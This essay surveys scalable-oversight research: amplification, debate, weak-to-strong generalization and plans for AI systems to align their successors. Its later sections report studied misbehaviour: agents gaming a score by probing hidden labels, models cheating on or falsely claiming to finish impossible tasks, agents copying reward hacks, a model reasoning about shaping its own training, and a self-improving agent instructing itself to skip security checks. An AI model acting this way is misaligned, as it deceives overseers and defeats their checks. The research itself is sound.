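The argument for safety is an induction. If the current model is trying to help, then a team made up of the person and several copies of the model should also be trying to help. If training preserves this, the improved model will be trying to help too, and the argument applies again. Both conditions have to hold in every round.

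The 2018 experiments tested whether the cycle works at all, using five kinds of puzzle with known answers. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would end up after up to 63 shuffles. A short program took the person's place and split the problem into smaller ones, for example turning 20 shuffles into 10 shuffles and then 10 more. For a single shuffle, the program received the correct answer directly rather than from the model.

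The model trained by amplification was never given correct answers to the full puzzles, yet it learned to solve them almost as quickly as a model that was. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a puzzle, because a second model learned to imitate the splitting.

The model was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model was at the level below, because the team needed several correct answers from the model at once. These losses were tolerable over the five levels of the shuffling puzzle. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real tasks. The experiments also measured only accuracy, so they are evidence that amplification can carry a capability upward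 but don't show whether it preserves good intentions.

### Two weak points in the induction

A system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. A single logic gate is harmless, but enough of them wired together can run any program, including a dangerous one. Similarly, a copy that sees only a fragment of a question may not be able to tell how its answer will be used.

Supporters can reply that the induction requires copies that are trying to help and a person who decides how to use their work, not just harmless answers. This is a better starting point than logic gates, but nobody has proved that a team of helpful copies stays helpful. The person's role may also shrink over time, since Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated model might eventually choose the subquestions too.

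A related objection is that some work can't be split up. Someone who has studied a subject for six months knows things that a series of newcomers, each with one day and a short note from the previous one, might never work out. Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies can work one after another, that they have no office politics, and that human organizations often outperform individuals. This answers the worry that the copies have to work in parallel, but the notes between them may still be too short.

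The other weak point is training. A rule of logic preserves truth in every case, whereas a model learns from a limited set of examples, and many different models would fit them, including some that might behave badly elsewhere. Developers can search for inputs that trigger bad behavior or try to inspect the model's internal workings, but a flaw can escape both checks.

### Amplifying reliability

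Amplification also makes rare failures more common. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, calculates that if a model misbehaves in 1 percent of its decisions and a task combines ten decisions, the task fails 9.6 percent of the time.

In 2016 Christiano proposed alternating this kind of step with *reliability amplification*, which combines several copies to make failures rarer rather than to answer harder questions. The simplest version is a majority vote. If three copies vote on each of the ten decisions, and each errs independently 1 percent of the time, the task fails only 0.3 percent of the time. But if each copy errs 5 percent of the time, the task fails 7 percent of the time, and further rounds make it worse. This scheme therefore also has a threshold, at a failure rate of about 3.5 percent per copy.

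But copies of one model, like copies of one program, will probably make the same mistakes. Long written answers also rarely match word for word, so someone or something has to decide which ones agree.

### Recursive reward modeling

A *reward model* learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new result, and developers use its predictions to train other AI systems. In 2018 Jan Leike and colleagues proposed doing this recursively, so that systems trained in one round help people evaluate the systems in the next. To rate a long computer program, for instance, a person might have one assistant summarize it and another look for security holes.

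The scheme works only if evaluating a result is easier than producing it and the evaluation can be split into tasks that earlier assistants can handle. It has much the same weak point as amplification. If the assistants overlook a kind of flaw, the person they help will too, and the next system will earn high ratings for work that contains it.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to compete for a human judge's approval. Each gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a vacation and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of argument, but two strong opponents chose it because they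 thought it would decide the matter.

The central claim behind debate is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, judging a debate about a question is easier than answering it directly, and models trained to win will learn to be honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" supports its claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the judge with a program that has to finish reasonably quickly. By itself, such a program can solve the problems in a class called P. If someone gives it a proposed solution to check, like a completed sudoku, it can handle the class NP. If it judges a debate between two players who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, it can handle PSPACE, the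 problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. Most specialists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can achieve this. Suppose Alice claims there are 50,847,535 primes below a billion, which is one too many. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong figure. They repeat the process on that half, and after about 30 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime. If Alice had given the right total, Bob could not have won.

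The induction in this example goes from the whole claim down to its parts. Every false claim has at least one false part, so if you keep splitting the false part, you eventually reach one small enough for the judge to see that it is false.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar, who could both see the whole image, took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time. The liar had to name a false digit at the start, and without that rule the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4 percent. The liar also couldn't misreport a pixel, and few real judges have that protection.

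In theory, once judges are good enough, they no longer limit what debate can achieve. Irving and colleagues did not know whether people are that good, since people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Using two copies of the same model keeps the debaters evenly matched, but both may miss the same flaw.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half is wrong. The theory assumes he has unlimited computing power for this, which no real model has.

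*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which the problem appeared in practice, when people debated physics questions. The researchers had already closed several loopholes. For example, some debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so a new rule let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had gone. But dishonest debaters could still make *obfuscated arguments*, which were long arguments that contained a fatal error, though neither side knew where the error was.

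Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no smaller prime factors, because there are none below a certain number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false but can't say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every small range contains no factor. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is hard. They found no similar clue in the physics arguments.

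An argument with 1,000 steps and a single flaw will pass a random check of one step 99.9 percent of the time. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few of them. They think many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be justifiably 90 percent sure of something because of long experience, but unable to break that experience into steps an outsider could check. The same problem probably limits iterated amplification, because a person relies on many subanswers and may not be able to find the wrong one.

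*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, gives rules under which the honest side has the advantage even with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form people could judge, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short debates but give Bob a different job:

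1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and splits her argument into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They continue until the human judge can settle the remaining claim.

Alice gains points and Bob loses them if Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named. Bob therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 has no factors because there are none in any of ten ranges, one of which contains the smaller factor. Bob can say that each subclaim is 90 percent likely to be true but that exactly one is false, which means Alice's main claim is false. Alice doesn't know which range contains the factor, so she can't show that any of his probabilities is far off.

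Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable Bob with a moderate multiple of a dishonest Alice's computing power can limit her average score. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob under two assumptions. *Provability* means that Alice can correctly answer every subquestion her argument raises. *Stability* means that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is a fixed number.

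If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the favorable ones would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. A 100-step proof in which every step must be correct has a *ρ* of 100. Bob can give each step only a 1 percent chance of error and still claim that the proof certainly fails somewhere, so Alice would lose even if her proof was correct.

The protocol rejects such arguments whether they are true or false, because it cannot distinguish the two cases. Rejecting a true argument is a safer mistake than accepting a false one. Obfuscated arguments no longer help a liar win, but honest provers still lose when every argument they can find is fragile. For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could supply proofs in Lean instead.

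The theorem may also be hard to use in practice. Training needs roughly *ρᵈ* debates of *d* rounds to produce a useful signal, or about a million when *ρ* is 4 and *d* is 10. The bound on Bob's computing power contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the true answers, so it shows that a good Bob exists but not that training will find one.

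A July 2026 revision also corrects the main theorem, which was wrong in an earlier version because of how it defined stability. The proof doesn't cover systematic mistakes by the human judge or the possibility that debaters hide information in their subclaims.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Amplification and debate try to improve the supervision that a model receives. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how well a strong model can do when the supervision stays poor. Nobody could test this with people supervising a superhuman model, so the OpenAI team used a small model to supervise a large one:

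1. They trained a small model on correct answers, which made it a passable supervisor.
2. The small model labeled new examples, with some mistakes.
3. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its score was the ceiling.

They reported the share of the gap that the student closed:

*performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)*

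If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 70 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better than that because the large model may already be able to do the task, in which case the labels only have to specify which task people want done.

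| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers raised the hardest case from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Passing labels through intermediate models helped substantially |
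| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies, without the preferences, added about 10 to 20 points |

The students nearly always beat their supervisors, which was not obvious in advance. But they did worst on the task closest to alignment, predicting people's preferences, where they recovered very little of the performance gap. Developers use such predictions to shape how chatbots behave.

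Students also learned some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires the correct answers, which people would not have for a superhuman model.

### Passing supervision through intermediate models

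Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping directly. They had the smallest model label examples for a slightly larger one instead of for the largest. That model labeled examples for a second intermediate model, which then labeled examples for the largest.

This worked much better on chess puzzles than a single large step did, especially for the biggest students. In preliminary tests it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a wider gap between supervisor and student did a lot of damage on chess but no extra harm on the other tasks, which left little for smaller steps to fix. They concluded that simple bootstrapping would not be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

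They also give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. The large models had learned from text by people who could already do these tasks, but a superhuman model's best abilities may not appear in any text. Future models may also be very good at predicting what people will say, and so at reproducing human mistakes. In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors, perhaps because a small model's errors are hard to imitate.

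Weak-to-strong generalization needs the intended task to be "salient" to the strong model, meaning the model already represents it clearly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds theoretical conditions. The weak supervisor must do well on new examples, and its confidence must match its accuracy, so that when it is 90 percent sure, it is right about 90 percent of the time. The strong model must also not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

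### AI agents work on the problem

AI agents achieved a much higher score in work Anthropic published in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The task was again to predict which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, for about $18,000.

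Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' methods simple and intuitive but called a few "alien". One of these kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped them, and it recovered 75 percent.

The 97 percent is probably somewhat inflated. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On other tasks they found ways to ignore the supervisor, such as running code to see whether it worked. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

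Results on new data were more mixed. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, while a second worked on mathematics but not coding. A third had recovered 78 percent in the original experiment, but when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they drew out the larger model's existing knowledge poorly.

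Wen and colleagues chose this problem partly because a computer could score every attempt against hidden correct answers. They hope a general solution would also work on problems where nobody knows the correct answers, but developers could not use such scores there to check whether the agents had found a better method or another trick.

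## Can AI systems be relied on to align their successors?

Several AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the research needed to align more capable ones. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* describes the plan in two steps. Developers first build AI that can do AI research but isn't yet powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival, then use it to speed up alignment research, hopefully enough to solve the remaining problems. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several individual researchers have versions of this plan.

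In 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which treats the plan as a chain of agents. The chain starts with Agent 0, which must not be scheming. At each step, people and copies of Agent N produce an *overall safety assessment* of whether Agent N+1 is scheming. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, Agent N can do the research that Agent N+1 requires.

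Agent N+1 will also have to help assess Agent N+2, so an assessment of Agent N+1 has to estimate whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to rely on it. If nobody could evaluate that research, the chain of successors would end with Agent N+1 even if it behaved well, much as the dam-controlling agent that used PA could open valves but could not approve a successor.

### Mistakes without sabotage

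The plan could fail because an agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next agent. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside. They argue that honest agents and careful people could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. Alignment research has many of these harder tasks, because nobody can safely put a powerful agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers instead use honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and measurements of a model's internal workings, and someone then has to judge how much they can infer about the agent from the results.

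Combining the results is another such task. Suppose researchers initially think Agent N+1 has a 50 percent chance of scheming. Ten papers each report a reassuring result, which a safe agent would always produce and a scheming one would produce half the time. If the results are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that would make any agent pass the tests. The probability of scheming is then about 9 percent. The first estimate would be too low by a factor of about 90, even if each paper reported its own uncertainty correctly.

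Human research has the same problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse when agents do the work. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Copies of one model share their training, so their papers have more hidden connections. Agents can write far more papers than people can read, and eventually they may use arguments that people can't follow.

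In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. BIPM likewise corrected old certificates after it found the error in its unit of mass. Alignment researchers cannot learn from mistakes as safely, because an overconfident assessment could lead developers to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the error. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that handing research over to AI systems might seem to go well at first, which would make it easy to become complacent.

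Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that are easier to supervise and hope the skill carries over, but checking whether it has would mean judging the hard task. They could also use a method such as debate to break the hard task into pieces, but some pieces would still need difficult judgments, and existing methods don't have a good way to recombine pieces whose uncertainties are connected.

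### The case for trying

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Following Jan Leike, he calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Building such a system should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build the research system first and then use its help. Building the research system first might also work when people could not align a superintelligence alone. This is a good reason to prefer that route, though it doesn't show that either route leads to safety.

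Carlsmith would begin with the research that is easiest to check. Experiments and mathematics have a much better record of settling disagreements than philosophy or predictions about the distant future. AI agents could first do a very large amount of experimental work, including tests of oversight methods, to help people evaluate the more conceptual work later. Carlsmith also takes some comfort in expecting that companies will put effort into evaluating AI research, because many industries will want research they can rely on.

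A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that alignment is harder to check than capabilities because it depends on human judgment, which may be faulty. Companies can eventually measure capabilities by something as objective as revenue, and they can recover from a failure and try again.

Much of the disagreement depends on how cleanly experimental work can be separated from judgment. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing another agent has to decide which behaviors to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results. Carlsmith's order would give people a lot of reliable help before they reach the hard part if these small decisions rarely matter, but if they often matter, people would face the hard part from the start.

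*How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (Clymer, 2025) proposes that AI systems should take over when they would do the job at least as well as the human researchers they replace. In a discussion below the post, Clymer illustrated the idea with an AI system that imitates a top researcher working for three months. Copies of this system create one that imitates the same researcher working for six months, which then creates one that imitates a year of work, and so on up to decades.

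Yudkowsky objected that a system trained on flawed judgments will produce flawed results. For example, if a foundation holds an essay contest to learn what it has got wrong, but its judges keep rewarding essays that reassure them, an AI system trained on their verdicts will learn to be reassuring. Clymer agreed that training on such verdicts would fail, and said that agents should instead learn how people improve their opinions as they get more time and evidence. Clymer argued that if each step is small, the main remaining danger is an agent that behaves well only while people are assessing it.

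Another commenter asked what developers would do if they found such an agent, since training away the signs might only make it better at hiding. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and using a different one to test whether the problem was solved. The commenter replied that researchers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the problem or just the evidence of it. Clymer accepted that this would be tricky and left the details to later posts. This is a large gap, because the rest of the proposal depends on being able to tell whether the problem is gone.

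Michael Dickens rejects the whole approach in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025). He argues that companies planning to have AI solve alignment are admitting that they don't expect to solve it themselves. They therefore face a problem of unknown but considerable difficulty, and they intend to solve it with a technique that nobody has ever used. This doesn't show that the technique will fail, but it is a strong argument against relying on it. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he thinks that limiting the pace of AI development remains extremely important. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* raises a more practical doubt about whether companies will spend their resources on alignment once they have human-level AI.

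### What developers know about the first agent

Nobody can read a language model the way a person can read all 357 bytes of Guix's hex0, so the evidence about Agent 0 has to come mostly from its behavior.

Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers published in spring 2026 on how models handle impossible tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45 percent of the time when Anthropic gave it coding tasks that it could not complete honestly. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible coding task in 29 percent of samples. Researchers can still catch many such problems easily, because models often write down what they intend to do or deceive people in obvious ways. That makes it less likely that today's models are hiding elaborate plans, but it is weak evidence about models that are better at concealment.

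Good behavior in a test is also weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of training, a model's reasoning about its situation could become so elaborate that researchers had trouble telling whether it thought it was being tested for alignment. The seed in this chain therefore has some outside support, but much less than a small program or a set of standard axioms has.

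### How often a weaker overseer succeeds

In this chain, a weaker system checks a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often this would work by having language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it.

Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other chatbots, and separate ratings for its skill as overseer and as opponent in each game. They used these ratings to estimate how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher, using the best number of intermediate steps.

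| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who benefits more from greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hostile player in a group by discussion | 13.5% | The overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | The overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% | The opponent |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a simulated story | 9.4% | The overseer |

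Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. All four figures are far too low for a chain in which one failure could be disastrous, and they fall further as the gap grows.

Intermediate steps help only in some games. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, as in Hooper's chain of witnesses. Suppose skill in a game rises point for point with general ability, and the overseer has a built-in advantage worth 400 points. Its chance of successfully overseeing a model rated 800 points higher is 9 percent in a single step. Using intermediate models raises this to 25 percent with two steps and 33 percent with four, but a fifth step lowers it slightly. Without the built-in advantage, a single step is best, but it succeeds only 1 percent of the time.

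This suggests choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer starts ahead of its opponent and gains more from being smarter. In Debate, the overseer did gain more, since better models became better judges but not more successful debaters. But in Backdoor Code, the opponents' skill rose faster than the overseers'. Stronger opponents succeeded more often because they were more likely to produce a working fault, not because their faults were harder to find.

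Engels and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested each step separately, while in a real chain one step might make the next more or less likely to fail. They also told the models to act as opponents, which may poorly imitate a model that really has other goals. The models date from early 2025 or before and are much weaker than today's, so the percentages are probably out of date. The finding that smaller steps don't automatically make oversight work still holds.

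### Flaws that successors inherit

Thompson's back door survived because each compiler built the next. AI systems increasingly help build their successors too, by writing training examples, grading answers and changing the software around a model. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behavior developers choose for current models will strongly influence later models, even though companies describe their guidelines as provisional.

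Models can also pass on traits that nobody chose. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a language model favor owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers, then trained another copy of the original model on the lists. That copy named owls as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. When the first model was misaligned, the second sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations from the lists.

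As with the source code of Thompson's compiler, a reviewer could read every line of the training data and find nothing wrong. The trait generally did not pass between models with different starting parameters, so an unrelated model could break the chain, as an unrelated compiler does in diverse double-compiling.

Thompson wrote the back door deliberately and the compiler reproduced it exactly, whereas subliminal learning requires no attacker and passes the trait on imperfectly. Cloud, Le and colleagues explain the transfer partly with a theorem: when two models start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on the first model's output moves the second toward the first in general, not only on the subject of that output. The most serious difference is in detection. Double-compiling works because a clean compiler should produce one exact binary, but nobody can specify what a clean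 model's parameters should be, so training with an unrelated model gives a different result whether or not the original was flawed.

A more direct parallel comes from an agent that rewrites its own instructions and its own method of improvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers contaminated the tests that guided these changes. The agent gave itself a lasting instruction to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless new tasks, and kept doing so after further rounds of improvement on clean tests.

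A chain like this is sound only if something removes flaws at least as fast as they enter. Clymer compares a healthy chain to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the center after a small push. Varied agents might notice and repair one another's faults, but Clymer doesn't know whether they would. The clean rounds did not restore the contaminated system, and the language models that learned repeatedly from their own answers became less safe.

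Unlike users of a compiler whose earlier versions are lost, AI developers can keep old models and training data, go back to a version from before the flaw, and start again. This works only if, before the flawed agent causes serious harm, they notice the flaw and work out when it entered.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A plan that relies on many agents checking one another needs them to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Independent guesses among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

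*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges prefer the answers of models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This trend is bad for a chain of models that each align their successor, because the most capable checkers would be the least independent. The results make it hard to defend an assumption of independence, but they mostly concern questions with known answers, so they don't measure how often models would make the same mistake in a safety assessment.

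Alignment techniques may share weaknesses too. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that if ten techniques each fail one time in ten, independently, all ten fail together only once in 10 billion times. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten. They compared seven techniques, including debate, iterated amplification and weak-to-strong generalization, against seven conditions that might make them fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, with notable differences. Their analysis was theoretical and didn't measure how strongly the failures are correlated, but it suggests that a somewhat less reliable technique can be worth more than a better one if it fails for different reasons.

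### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also lose their independence by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade working around the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

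When working alone, 7 percent of agents broke the rule. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. The model and the rule were the same in both cases, so a safety test of single agents would have missed most of the problem.

Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. The reviewer was good at catching cheats, but the rejected work stayed in the record, where other agents could see a method that worked.

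Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, but 82 percent cheated when the record labeled it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

Some results favored the plan. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so this result may depend on the setting. The habit of cheating also mostly did not carry over to new agents. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70 percent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. New agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated on 39 percent.

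The experiments changed what agents read, not their parameters. It is still unknown whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it got into a successor's training data, and that question matters more for a chain of agents. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all used programming problems with a faulty test.

### Models that consider their own training

Each step of the chain involves training, so the guarantee must still hold afterward. An agent that understands how training works might try to influence the result.

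Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, found early signs of a language model reasoning about how its actions would shape future models. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally did this in tests that did not mention training or future models. For example, it considered that a misaligned action might be rewarded and so become more likely later. The researchers had not tried to produce this behavior. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* refers to similar evidence, including models that describe their successors as future versions of themselves.

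In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect goals it thought its developers wanted. An agent that did this reliably could help a good guarantee survive training. But a misaligned agent could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, keep its own goals and pursue them afterward. Both agents would behave much the same during training, so that behavior would do little to show whether an agent was misaligned.

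Højmark and Newman think the reasoning probably arose as the model tried to work out how to earn rewards in training. They recommend that researchers look for it throughout training instead of testing only the finished model. That would at least give researchers a chance to see the reasoning develop before a model learned to stop writing it down.

### Starting with verified compilers

A chain of AI systems could begin with a task where people can state exactly what the result must guarantee. Writing a verified compiler like CompCert is a good candidate. Agent N could write a compiler and a proof that it is correct, which a small proof checker would accept or reject. Agent N+1 could then write a better compiler and a new proof for the same checker to examine.

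This fits Carlsmith's advice to begin with research that people can check by formal methods, and it avoids many of the difficulties above. Nobody would have to know whether Agent N was scheming, because the checker would test its proof in the same way as anyone else's. An inherited flaw in an agent would matter only if it could get a false proof accepted. People could read the seed, which would be the checker and the statement of the theorem, and could later repeat every check with other checkers. The false proofs that Lean accepted in 2026 show that even this chain would need care, especially if the agents had learned to search for proofs that pass the checker.

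Such a chain would also show how well the wider plan works in a case where people can find out the right answer. Researchers could ask agents and human reviewers to judge each compiler without the proof, then compare their verdicts with the checker's. Bowkis and colleagues recommend studying hard judgments in settings like this. The results would give a rough idea of how many errors people miss and whether several agents miss the same ones.

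The guarantee would cover the compilers, however, not the agents that wrote them. A scheming agent could write a correct compiler if that suited its purposes. Extending the method to the agents would require a precise definition of what it means for an agent not to be scheming, and a way to prove that a model with billions of parameters meets it. Clymer thinks AI systems may eventually learn to train successors with formal proofs of this kind, but that human researchers would be obsolete long before then. The earlier steps would still depend on tests and human judgment.
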